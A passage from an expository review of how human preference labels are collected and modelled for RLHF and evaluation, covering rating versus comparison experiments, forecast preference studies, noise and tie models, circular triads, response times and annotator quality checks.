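The Wikipedia task is the fairest test, because both versions had the same number of trials and drew their annotators from the same groups of students. Comparing sharply raised agreement and self-consistency on clarity, with self-consistency rising from 0.53 to 0.69. On fluency, it did slightly worse on every measure. Belz and Kow suggest that this may be partly because annotators compared every program with the same human text.

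Even here, the screens also differed in their highlighting. Both versions highlighted the references to people, but the preference version used a second colour for those that differed between the two texts, so annotators could find the differences quickly. This may have helped them judge whether each reference was clear, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the colours from the effect of comparing two texts.

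For the picture descriptions, the apparent drop in agreement on fluency comes from the number of annotators. Even if m annotators rank the systems at random, W averages 1/m, which is 0.125 for 8 people but only 0.036 for 28. A fairer figure is the average correlation between two annotators' rankings:

r = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

This gives about the same agreement on fluency for ratings (0.63) and comparisons (0.64), but higher agreement on clarity for comparisons (0.56) than for ratings (0.40). Both versions used sliders, which is further evidence that the slider did not cause the gain. In the rating version, annotators placed their scores on very different parts of the slider, and for clarity these personal habits affected the scores more than the differences between systems did.

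Comparing texts therefore seems to have made clarity easier to judge in all three tasks, while the evidence that it helped with fluency is weak. Belz and Kow's explanation is that annotators found it hard to judge the clarity of a text by itself. From ratings alone, a researcher might have concluded that the Wikipedia programs differed less in clarity than in fluency, when in fact annotators were having trouble rating clarity.

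The number of pairs grows quickly when every system is compared with every other, from 55 pairs for 11 systems to 190 for 20. Belz and Kow note that people usually compare much faster than they rate, which makes up for some of the added time. Comparing each system with only a few reference systems takes fewer comparisons, and the Wikipedia task used just one reference system.

### Forecast readers who preferred the computer

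The annotators in the wind experiment did not need to know anything about sailing, whereas an earlier study asked people who used such forecasts. Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005), in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, had found that human forecasters chose different words for the same data and sometimes meant different things by the same word. The researchers built a program, SumTime-Mousam, that used words consistently and avoided those that forecasters understood differently.

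Reiter's lecture slides on the study, *NLG Evaluation*, describe how just over 70 regular readers of marine forecasts compared texts for five sets of weather data. Each set had a human forecast, the program's forecast and a hybrid that expressed the human forecaster's content in the program's words. Readers saw two of the three versions and said which was easier to read, which was more accurate and which was more appropriate. They could also answer "same".

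Readers found the program's forecast more appropriate than the human one in 43% of answers, less appropriate in 27%, and the "same" in 30%. The hybrid had the same content as the human forecast but was easier to read in 51% of answers and harder in 17%, so the difference must come from the wording. The program's own forecast was easier to read than the human one in 41% of answers and harder in 36%, a small difference that could be chance.

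Readers also called the program's forecast more accurate, by 51% to 33%. This result is significant by the usual standard (p = 0.011), but the team had planned only two tests, of whether the program's texts were more appropriate and whether the hybrids were easier to read. Both results met the team's threshold of 0.025, which was stricter than usual because there were two tests. Reiter does not count the accuracy result because a researcher who looks through enough unplanned comparisons will eventually find one that seems significant by luck.

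The study did not randomise the order of the questions and texts. If the program's forecast tended to appear in the same position, a habit of favouring that position would look like a preference for the program. Between 15% and 34% of answers, depending on the question, were "same", and a forced choice would have turned all of them into preferences.

### Sales forecasts that nobody compared by eye

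In *TimeHF*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied RLHF to numerical forecasts. They trained a large forecasting model for the Chinese retailer JD.com on pairs of sales predictions, one labelled good and the other bad. They describe the pairs as a way to teach the model the unspoken knowledge of experienced forecasters.

The main text attributes the predictions to small forecasting models built by the company's data analysts. According to the appendix, business experts in fields such as books and home appliances supplied forecasts, which the team paired with the large model's predictions. In both accounts, people contributed candidates, but the preference label depended only on which prediction had the smaller error, so an expert's forecast could be the bad example.

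The project collected 4,532 such pairs. It also used 10,585 pairs from four public datasets, which engineers labelled by hand. The paper does not describe what these engineers saw or how they decided.

The preference step increased the model's accuracy gain over JD.com's existing system from 11.0% to 14.8%, and from 9.5% to 29.5% for products that rarely sell. This suggests that the pairs contained useful information, but it isn't evidence that human judgements of forecasts do, because the sales labels were derived from forecast error.

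In *Expert-Guided Forecast Editing for Time-Series Foundation Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present a method that generates possible changes to a finished forecast. An expert then scores a few of them, though in this study the expert was entirely simulated. Their motivating example is a retail planner who sees a predicted surge in demand but knows that the warehouse cannot hold enough stock to meet it.

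In the main experiments, a program with access to the actual future values simulated the expert. It calculated each candidate forecast's squared error and converted it into a rating on a three- or five-point scale, or used the Bradley–Terry model to convert the errors into a choice between two forecasts. With this feedback, the method improved forecasts across 78 datasets. The simulated expert differs greatly from the planner, who does not know the future but knows something about the warehouse that is missing from the sales history. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation omits a real analyst's noise, misjudged confidence and background knowledge, and they leave tests with people to future work.

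### Choosing a path for a car

A forecast of a self-driving car's path can also serve as a proposal for how it should drive. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements of such paths for Waymo, the self-driving car company. Their dataset contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. At chosen moments in these recordings, expert annotators scored three possible paths for the car's next five seconds on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers made sure that at least one of the three scored above 6.

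These are ratings, but three different scores also rank the paths, which implies three pairwise preferences. Waymo wanted the ratings because the usual measure, the distance between a predicted path and the one the car took, treats only one path as correct. A driver can often pass an obstacle safely on either side, but if the recorded car went left, a prediction that goes right gets a large error, and one that hits the obstacle may get a smaller one.

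*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) explains how Waymo applies the scores to new predictions. A prediction close enough to one of the three paths receives that path's score, and moving closer may not raise it. The annotator-based score can therefore disagree with a measure of distance to the annotators' favourite path. The team had an AI model choose among 12 predicted paths in each scene. Compared with the forecasting model's most likely path, the AI model's choices reduced that distance by 7.8% but raised the score by only 1.0%.

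The team also trained some forecasting models on preferences derived from the human scores and others on the AI's preferences. Training on the AI's preferences gave a higher annotator-based score (8.16 against 8.01), while training on the human preferences gave a smaller distance error (2.67 metres against 2.88). The AI supplied 11 pairs per scene and the annotators at most three, so the result does not show whose judgements were better.

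In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) showed 21 participants pairs of short videos side by side and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each video showed a car's path from above on a simplified map. The researchers compared the participants' choices in seven traffic scenes with a rule that ranks paths by safety first, then by how close the car ends to its target, then by path length. The rule matched 124 of 146 choices, or 85%.

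All 21 participants rejected a path that hit another car, and 20 rejected one that hit a pedestrian. But 7 of the 20 who answered the last question chose a path that hit a cyclist. Pohl and colleagues doubt that these people found the collision acceptable and think it more likely that the cyclist was hard to see on the simplified map. They did not test this by drawing the cyclist more clearly and asking again. If they are right, the drawing made about a third of the preference labels for that scene wrong, and a model trained on those labels would learn that hitting a cyclist is sometimes acceptable.

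### Checking a preference against what happened

Researchers can record which of two forecasts an annotator prefers before the outcome is known, then check whether that forecast came closer. Most preference labels, such as a choice between two poems, lack this check on validity. None of the studies above reports how often people choosing in advance picked the forecast that proved closer.

Such a check needs many forecasts, because the worse one is sometimes closer to the outcome by luck. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% every day, forecaster A always says 70%, and forecaster B always says 50%. B's forecast is closer on the 30% of days that stay dry, so an annotator who sensibly preferred A every time would seem to be wrong on those days.

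The standard remedy is to average a score over many days. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), so lower is better. A scores 0.09 on wet days and 0.49 on dry ones, with a long-run average of 0.21, while B always scores 0.25. Even so, A has only a 77% chance of having the better average after 20 days, rising to about 98% after 100. Researchers should therefore judge annotators on a long series of choices and be wary of using single outcomes as check items.

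Annotators can also choose after the outcome is known. In *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar*, Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) asked 56 meteorologists at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, to rank forecasts of rain over the next 90 minutes. Each meteorologist ranked three forecasts for each of 20 events. The screen showed the radar picture at the start, the rain that fell, and the three forecasts, which were in random order and not labelled with the names of the methods. The instructions were to base preferences on accuracy and value.

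The researchers' new model came first in 89% of cases with medium rain and 90% with heavy rain. In a case they examined closely, common accuracy scores did not reflect the clear difference that experts saw. One competitor, also an AI model, produced blurred maps that spread light rain over a wide area. Blurring can improve scores that check each square of the map separately, because it avoids placing a heavy shower in the wrong square. But a blurred map is much less useful to a meteorologist who has to warn about heavy showers.

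A preference for sharp forecasts can also lead people to choose inaccurate ones. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that people evaluating estimates given as ranges often preferred a narrow range that missed the true value to a wide range that contained it. They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, since a range can be correct but so wide that it tells the reader almost nothing.

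Whether such a preference is a mistake depends on how often the forecasters meant their ranges to contain the true value. Suppose one forecast gives 10 to 50 mm of rain, another gives 18 to 22 mm, and 24 mm falls. A common scoring rule adds a range's width to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. If the ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, the penalty is 20 points per millimetre, so the wide range scores 40 and the narrow one 44. If they were meant to contain it 80% of the time, the penalty is 10 points per millimetre, so the wide range still scores 40 but the narrow one scores 24. An annotator who does not know which percentage was intended cannot tell which forecast is better.

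Ravuri and colleagues' experiment raises a similar question, since a blurred map resembles a wide range. They interviewed a fifth of the meteorologists and concluded that realistic-looking maps had not swayed them, but people may not know what influenced them. The experiment also did not include a sharp map that was clearly wrong, so it did not test whether experts would make the choice that Yaniv and Foster observed.

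For some purposes, the best check is whether a candidate helps people make better decisions. Reiter's slides describe an experiment in which 35 medical staff chose treatments for premature babies using a graph, a text written by a person or a text written by a computer. They made the correct decision 39% of the time with the human text and 33% with the graph, yet they preferred the graph. The graph and texts summarised past data, but people could also prefer forecasts that help them less.

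Closeness to the outcome can also be the wrong standard for judging forecasts. Le and colleagues tested their method on the movement of atoms in a solid, where the recorded path is only one of many that chance could have produced. The unedited forecast had the smallest error, but it moved in flat steps, unlike real atoms. Edits that made the motion physically plausible increased the error.

### What annotators need to see

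The wind forecast experiments tested the answer format, and Reiter and colleagues tested the wording of forecasts. None of these studies kept the forecasts the same while varying the background information, the display of uncertainty or the scale of a chart, so the case for each rests on reasoning and a few suggestive failures.

Annotators need the recent history to judge a forecast of numbers. Someone who sees only two sales curves can't tell whether a December peak is a wild guess or happens every year. Ravuri and colleagues' interface showed the latest radar picture for this reason, but it also showed the outcome. Researchers who want to know which forecast people would trust in advance have to hide the outcome until the annotators have chosen.

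Uncertainty is harder to display. Ravuri and colleagues' model can produce many possible outcomes for the same event, but the meteorologists compared only one predicted sequence from each method, so they could not judge whether a method's forecasts expressed an appropriate amount of uncertainty. A screen that shows ranges should also state how often they are meant to contain the actual outcome.

Both forecasts should use the same axes and colours. Charting software often stretches each curve to fill its box, so a forecast that varies between 90 and 110 can appear to vary as much as one that ranges from 0 to 200. Annotators might then judge the drawing instead of the forecast, much as some of Pohl and colleagues' participants may have overlooked the cyclist.

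## What mathematical models of choice say about noisy labels

Simple models of choice show how well researchers can use a set of labels to distinguish between annotators' mistakes, wavering and real differences in taste, and which extra data would help.

### Why agreement has a ceiling

Suppose each annotator independently picks candidate A with probability p. Two annotators both pick A with probability p² and both pick B with probability (1 − p)², so

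P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.75, two annotators agree 0.5625 + 0.0625, or 62.5%, of the time. Agreement can't rise above this level unless p changes. A reward model that always predicts the more popular candidate matches 75% of the labels, so a model that agrees with annotators more often than they agree with each other is not necessarily a better judge than they are.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a single forced choice from each annotator reveals little about the cause of disagreement. They assume that people with no preference are equally likely to pick either side. The first two groups below repeat the coffee-tasting example, and the other two add people who can't tell which candidate is better. In all four groups, A gets 75% of the labels.

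| Group | Two people agree | One person repeats their choice | Share of "can't tell" answers, if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, preferring A three times in four | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Three quarters always prefer A, the rest always B | 62.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, the rest can never tell | 62.5% | 75% | 50% |
| Everyone prefers A half the time and can't tell otherwise | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |

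One label per person is not enough to tell any of these groups apart. Repeat labels show the stable split in the second group, but the first and fourth groups look the same unless annotators can answer "can't tell".

Saravanan and colleagues also show that self-consistency minus inter-annotator agreement measures stable differences between people. This gap is zero in the first and fourth groups, 37.5 percentage points in the second and 12.5 in the third. Their simulations used 512 single labels for each pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with a "can't tell" option. Most projects collect one to five labels per pair, but researchers can still estimate the average gap by pooling many pairs.

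The calculation assumes that annotators answer afresh the second time. If they remember and repeat their earlier choices, their preferences will seem more stable than they are. Annotators may also differ consistently without having different values. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates which label an annotator believes is right from stable habits, such as strictness. Someone who picks longer answers out of habit can give the same repeat labels as someone who values detail.

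### Random mistakes shrink the scores

Suppose 75% of people prefer A, but each annotator has a 10% chance of recording the opposite of what they meant. A then gets 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70% of the labels. The Bradley–Terry model turns 75% into a score gap of 1.10 and 70% into a gap of 0.85, so these errors shrink the gap by nearly a quarter.

Larger score gaps shrink even more. If 95% of people prefer A, the same flips reduce its share of the labels to 86% and the score gap from 2.94 to 1.82. A still comes out ahead in both examples, but by less than it would without the flips. Experiments are needed to measure how much this harms a trained model.

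A researcher who knows the flip rate f can undo its effect on average:

true share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

With f = 0.1, an observed 70% becomes 75% again. But the same 70% could also come from annotators who never make mistakes and prefer A 70% of the time, and we can't tell from the labels for this pair which explanation is right.

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random, because they reasoned that people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. This is equivalent to a 5% flip rate, since half of random answers match what the person would have chosen anyway. Without this assumption, one careless label can have a large effect on training. If the reward model scores A six points above B and the annotator picks B, the usual penalty is 6.0, but the assumption reduces it to about 2.95.

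*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes two models of carelessness. In the first, the annotator judges some pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. Picking at random on 20% of pairs has the same effect as a 10% flip rate. In the second, carelessness multiplies every score gap by a number between 0 and 1, so annotators make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones.

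Very easy pairs can show which model fits better. Both models can explain a drop in A's share from 75% to 70%. But on a pair where 99% of careful annotators would pick A, the coin-tossing model predicts a share of 89%, while the other predicts 97%.

### What extra votes can fix

Taking the majority answer of several annotators helps when their mistakes are independent. Suppose A is the better candidate and each annotator picks it with probability 0.75. The majority of three is right if all three pick A or exactly two do:

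0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

With five annotators, the majority is right 90% of the time. Extra votes help much less on close pairs. For example, if each annotator is right 55% of the time, taking the majority of three votes raises accuracy to only 57%.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) notes that results of this kind often assume mistakes are independent and equally likely for every annotator, which is often untrue in practice. In the 2020 summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, whereas the formula predicts 81%. The shortfall may have arisen because annotators shared some mistakes, because some pairs were much closer in quality than others, or because the researchers' own choices were unreliable.

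A bias that annotators share can make extra votes harmful. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 points, so 62% of people would pick A on quality alone. B is longer, and annotators treat its extra length as worth 0.9 points. This puts B ahead by 0.4 points, so only 40% of annotators pick A. A majority vote picks A 35% of the time with three annotators and 32% with five. As the number of annotators grows, the majority becomes almost certain to pick the worse answer.

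Position bias is easier to deal with because the software can change which candidate appears on the left. Suppose annotators pick the left-hand candidate without reading in 20% of cases and otherwise pick A 75% of the time. A gets 80% of the labels when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. Randomising the sides brings A's average share to 70%, so neither candidate benefits from its position.

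However, 70% is still less than 75%. Randomisation has turned the position bias into random error, with the same effect as a 10% flip rate. The software also needs to shuffle the sides separately for each annotator, since three people who all see A on the left share the same bias. Shuffling doesn't help with length bias, because moving an answer to the other side doesn't change its length.

### Two models of ties

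The Bradley–Terry model has no room for ties, but two extensions from 1967 and 1970 do. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind each. Rao and Kupper supposed that people can't perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold t. A's chance of winning is then

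P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB − t)))

B's chance has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie.

Davidson wanted to keep the odds of A against B the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. If a = exp(sA) and b = exp(sB), Davidson's model gives

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + 2v√(ab))

P(tie) = 2v√(ab) / (a + b + 2v√(ab))

where v controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good candidates tie half the time. With that setting and a score gap of 1.10, the models predict the following:

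| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share after discarding ties | A's share after splitting ties evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 50% | 40% | 10% | 83% | 70% |
| Davidson | 40% | 46% | 13% | 75% | 63% |

If Davidson's model is right, a researcher can discard ties and still recover the original 75%. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, discarding ties gives A more than 75%. Splitting each tie evenly, as Christiano and colleagues did, gives A less than 75% under both models.

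Chen and colleagues also added pairs of nearly equal candidates to the training data for translation and summarization models. The extra pairs made performance worse under the standard method, which assumes that every pair has a winner, but not under either tie model. The researchers used automatic scores to choose these pairs, so nobody had judged them to be ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), another paper that applied a tie model, also lacked human preference data with ties.

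When people do declare a tie, it may reflect the question more than the systems that answered it. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets in which 30–40% of contests between AI models ended in a draw. Draws were more common on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, such as naming the capital of France, which two models of very different ability can both answer correctly. Rating systems also predicted outcomes slightly better when they ignored draws.

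### Preferences that go in circles

Giving each candidate a score assumes that preferences form an order, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Kendall and Babington Smith studied cases where this fails, known as circular triads, in *On the method of paired comparisons* (1940).

Suppose an annotator compares three summaries on accuracy, brevity and tone:

| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
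|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

Suppose an annotator compares three summaries and picks whichever of each pair is better on more qualities. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. These choices form a circle, although the annotator has followed one rule without making a mistake. In *Further contributions to the theory of paired comparisons* (1954), Kendall suggested that circles may arise because a preference weighs several factors at once. He gave the chance to reveal circles as one reason to collect comparisons instead of rankings.

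A group can also have circular preferences when none of its members does. Suppose three annotators rank summaries A, B and C, one only by accuracy, another only by brevity and the third only by tone. Suppose also that two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent such a group preference, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If a developer fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, all three summaries get equal scores, so the model predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual votes divide two to one.

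Guessing also produces circles. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the three comparisons gets a circle in two of the eight possible outcomes. To judge whether an annotator has produced many circles, researchers can use Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply to AI judges:

consistency = 1 − (number of circular triads / largest possible number)

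Five candidates form ten groups of three, of which at most five can be circular. An annotator with two circular groups scores 0.6, which is hardly better than guessing, since guessing produces 2.5 circular groups on average and an expected score of 0.5. As the number of candidates grows, the expected score from guessing falls towards zero.

An annotator can get a high score and still judge badly. Someone who always picks the longer answer never produces a circle if the lengths all differ, because the lengths themselves form an order. Pokharel and colleagues note that the measure cannot detect a perfectly consistent bias. A judge could also produce no circles within each session but a different order every time. When Pokharel's team tested three AI models on ranking homeless households and emergency patients, Llama was the most consistent within a session and Qwen the most stable between sessions.

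Counting circles can also miss cases in which scores describe preferences poorly. The classical test based on circles had limited power to detect such cases in simulations for *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), because it checks only three candidates at a time.

Allowing ties creates new kinds of inconsistency, as *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) explains. An annotator might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. Under Rao and Kupper's threshold, this need not be a mistake, because the first two differences may be too small to notice while their sum is large enough.

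### What response times could add

A forced choice counts a mild preference the same as a strong one. Suppose three quarters of annotators prefer A by one point and the rest prefer B by four points. The average preference favours B by 0.25 points. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A gets 55% of the choices, so a single score for the whole group puts A ahead, and collecting more choices does not change that.

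*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the time people take to decide. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one candidate or the other. A strong preference moves the evidence towards a boundary quickly, so in the example above, annotators who strongly prefer B would decide in about half the time of those who mildly prefer A. If researchers ignore the times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley–Terry.

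The method weights each choice according to its response time, then averages the results. Echenique and colleagues prove that, if the model is right, this recovers the group's average preference even when each anonymous annotator answers only once. It also estimates the boundary from the response times, so researchers do not need to know it in advance.

They tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They compared its estimate of the group's average preference with a target they calculated by fitting each participant separately. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, their method reached about 0.998 and the choice-only method about 0.993 to 0.994. This supports the theory, but both methods were close to the target, and choosing between payments takes far less reading than comparing two chatbot answers.

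Reading time seriously complicates the method for text, because someone may take longer when an answer is long or when they read slowly. The method's main results leave out reading time and assume that everyone requires the same amount of evidence before deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss ways to relax these assumptions and acknowledge that some annotators may be more cautious than others.

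Carelessness is another problem. People who click without reading also answer quickly, and the method would treat their answers as strong preferences. Lv and colleagues' project on research reports instead flagged unusually fast answers for possible carelessness. Standard preference datasets do not yet include response times. Recording them would be easy, but interpreting them would require separate evidence of how carefully people read.

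### Catching and paying careless annotators

Check items can catch people who guess, but short tests also reject some careful people. Suppose an annotator sees ten two-way check items and needs eight correct answers to pass. A guesser passes 5.5% of the time (56 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes). Someone who is right 85% of the time passes 82% of the time, so the test rejects nearly one in five of these annotators.

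Lowering the pass mark to seven lets through 95% of the better annotators but also 17% of guessers. A longer test, with 20 items and a pass mark of 15, lets through 93% of the better annotators and only 2% of guessers.

Many annotators probably fall between these two types. Someone who guesses on half the items and is right on 85% of the rest gets 67.5% right overall and passes the ten-item test about a third of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency in the PluriHarms dataset varied gradually across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones.

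Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend check items that have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary pairs. They propose choosing pairs on which a reward model is very confident, and possibly having experts check them too. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared these disguised items with obvious attention checks that told people which option to select. Getting all the disguised items right predicted annotators' accuracy on the remaining pairs better than passing the attention checks did. However, if the reward model favours long answers, annotators with the same bias may pass more easily. Pairs with nearly certain answers also cannot test how well people judge close pairs.

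An expert could instead recheck an annotator's ordinary work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this works poorly when preferences differ. They model annotators who judge some pairs carefully and guess at random on the rest. Suppose careful people, including the expert, each pick response A 75% of the time. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert on 62.5% of pairs, one who is careful half the time on 56%, and one who always guesses on 50%. On three of the four public datasets the researchers examined, even an ideal expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell careful annotators from careless ones.

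Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. If careful people repeat 98% of their choices, those who are careful half the time repeat 74% and guessers 50%, so the groups are much easier to separate. The advantage shrinks if careful people often change their minds. If they repeat only 70% of their choices, the half-careful group repeats 60%. Showing pairs twice also won't catch someone who always chooses the longer answer, because they will make the same choice both times.

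The same paper models how pay affects effort. Annotators decide how careful to be, and the company can't observe their effort, so it pays them according to a check of their labels. One option, a bonus for reaching a pass mark, gives annotators little reason to do much better than the mark, especially on a long test. With 100 items and a pass mark of 80, someone who is right 90% of the time is almost certain to pass, so they gain almost nothing from becoming more accurate.

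The company can instead make pay rise steadily with the score, so that every improvement is rewarded. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal in which the company can observe effort perfectly. With n checked items, the company's loss relative to this ideal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. Going from 100 items to 400 therefore cuts the loss to about 44% of its earlier size under the bonus and 25% under proportional pay. These results assume that annotators dislike uncertain pay and choose their effort to suit their own interests. The paper does not test either scheme on real annotators.

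### What theory cannot supply

The models predict the effect of a given amount of error, but not how much error real labels contain. Even the 10% chance of a random answer in Christiano and colleagues' project was an assumption. The models also don't settle what people's scores measure. For example, people might judge a robot clip by the reward collected in it (partial return) or by how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best available (regret). Researchers have to measure flip rates, the effect of length and the share of stable disagreement for each task, because a figure from two-second clips may not apply to long research reports.

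## Experiments that change the question, the answer format or the display

Unlike the developers' projects, an experiment can change one part of an interface while keeping the candidates the same. Researchers have run experiments on the answer format, the question and the display, but most were small, and several changed more than one thing at a time.

### Rating or comparing the same candidates

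Belz and Kow used different annotators for their ratings and their comparisons of wind forecasts. In two later experiments, the same people both rated and compared the same candidates, and the experiments led to different conclusions.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting to judge 150 works. Five specialists judged the flower-and-bird paintings, five the landscapes and five the figure paintings. They first rated each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, choosing A, B or a tie. The specialists compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category.

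The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings in the category. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for ratings. With comparisons, an expert placed a painting an average of 5.4 places away from its position in the group's ranking, against 6.6 places with ratings. This error also varied less between experts with comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.99 places against 1.34 with ratings.

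The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though the researchers had shown them all reference paintings for the score levels and kept these available in a side panel. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

As in the wind forecast experiment, comparisons produced far more data than ratings. Each expert rated a painting once on each quality but compared it with about 24 others. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into choices, so that a 4 for one painting and a 3 for another counted as a choice of the first. On the same 612 pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for real comparisons and 0.306 for converted ratings. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs in the real comparisons and 29% in the converted ratings. Part of this remaining gap may come from the coarse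 scale, since two paintings that both score 4 count as a tie even if the expert prefers one of them. Practice may explain another part, because the experts always rated the paintings first and so already knew them when they made the comparisons.

The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7. One expert's comparisons, which took roughly seven hours, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings, which took roughly an hour and a half in total, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. This comparison favours the ratings, because three experts make up most of the panel they are compared with. Even so, a format that gives better labels per judgement may not give better labels per hour.

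The experts also varied in how often they declared a tie, from never to 25.7% of the time, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. Zhao and colleagues suspect that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. But an expert who finds the paintings hard to tell apart might both declare more ties and make more unusual choices. To test whether removing the tie option helps, researchers would have to withhold it from a random half of the annotators.

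Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no clear advantage for comparisons over ratings of single replies. They took 720 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, each with two possible replies. In one task, 33 computer science students rated single replies from 1 to 5. In the other, the students saw both replies, chose A, B or neither, and marked how large the difference was. Two students judged each conversation, the same two in both formats.

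Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons, but the first figure measures agreement on the score of one reply and the second measures agreement on the difference between two. Converting the ratings into choices gives a fairer test, and kappa was then 0.38 for the ratings and 0.40 for the comparisons. Two students made the same choice 54% of the time with converted ratings and 59% of the time with comparisons. They also made opposite choices more often with comparisons (19% against 14%), probably because two ratings on a five-point scale can easily tie.

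A student's comparison also matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things. But no student repeated a task in the same format, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, which was common in the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

Similarly, most of the conversations that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the conversation. With only two labels per conversation, though, one careless answer can create a strong disagreement that would probably not recur even if the format stayed the same.

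The two experiments' results may differ because comparing removes differences in how people use a scale, but not differences in what they look for. Zhao and colleagues gave their painting experts a written standard for each quality. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so one student could reward helpfulness and another caution. This cannot be the whole explanation, because comparing helped the painting experts most on overall quality and artistic conception, the vaguest of their five qualities. The experiments also differed in the annotators' expertise, the number of judgements per candidate and whether ratings always came first.

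### Two meanings of "better"

An annotator asked "Which path do you prefer?" has to decide how to judge the paths. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two rules for judging clips of behaviour. Partial return is the total reward within the clip, and regret is how far the clip's decisions fall short of the best available. Christiano and colleagues, and nearly everyone who followed them, assumed that people judge by partial return.

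*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a driving game. Each move subtracts one point, each coin collected adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the game.

Suppose two clips start five moves from the goal and each last three moves. In clip A, the van drives away from the goal and collects a coin on its third move. In clip B, it drives straight towards the goal. Clip A has a partial return of −3 + 1 = −2 and clip B has −3, so A ranks higher by partial return.

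Regret also takes account of where the van ends up:

regret = best total from the start − (points in the clip + best total from where the clip ends)

The best total from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. Clip B earns −3 and leaves the van two moves from the goal, and the best total from there is 48. Its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0, because every move was optimal. Clip A earns −2 but leaves the van eight moves from the goal, and the best total from there is 42, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5. Lower regret is better, so this rule favours B.

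Either quantity can serve as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, with the sign reversed for regret. If one point counts as one unit of score, partial return predicts that 73% of people will choose A, while regret predicts that over 99% will choose B. A developer who assumes the wrong rule will misread the labels. For example, if people choose B because the van is heading for the goal, software that assumes partial return will attribute their choice to what happened in those three moves, and may treat coins as bad.

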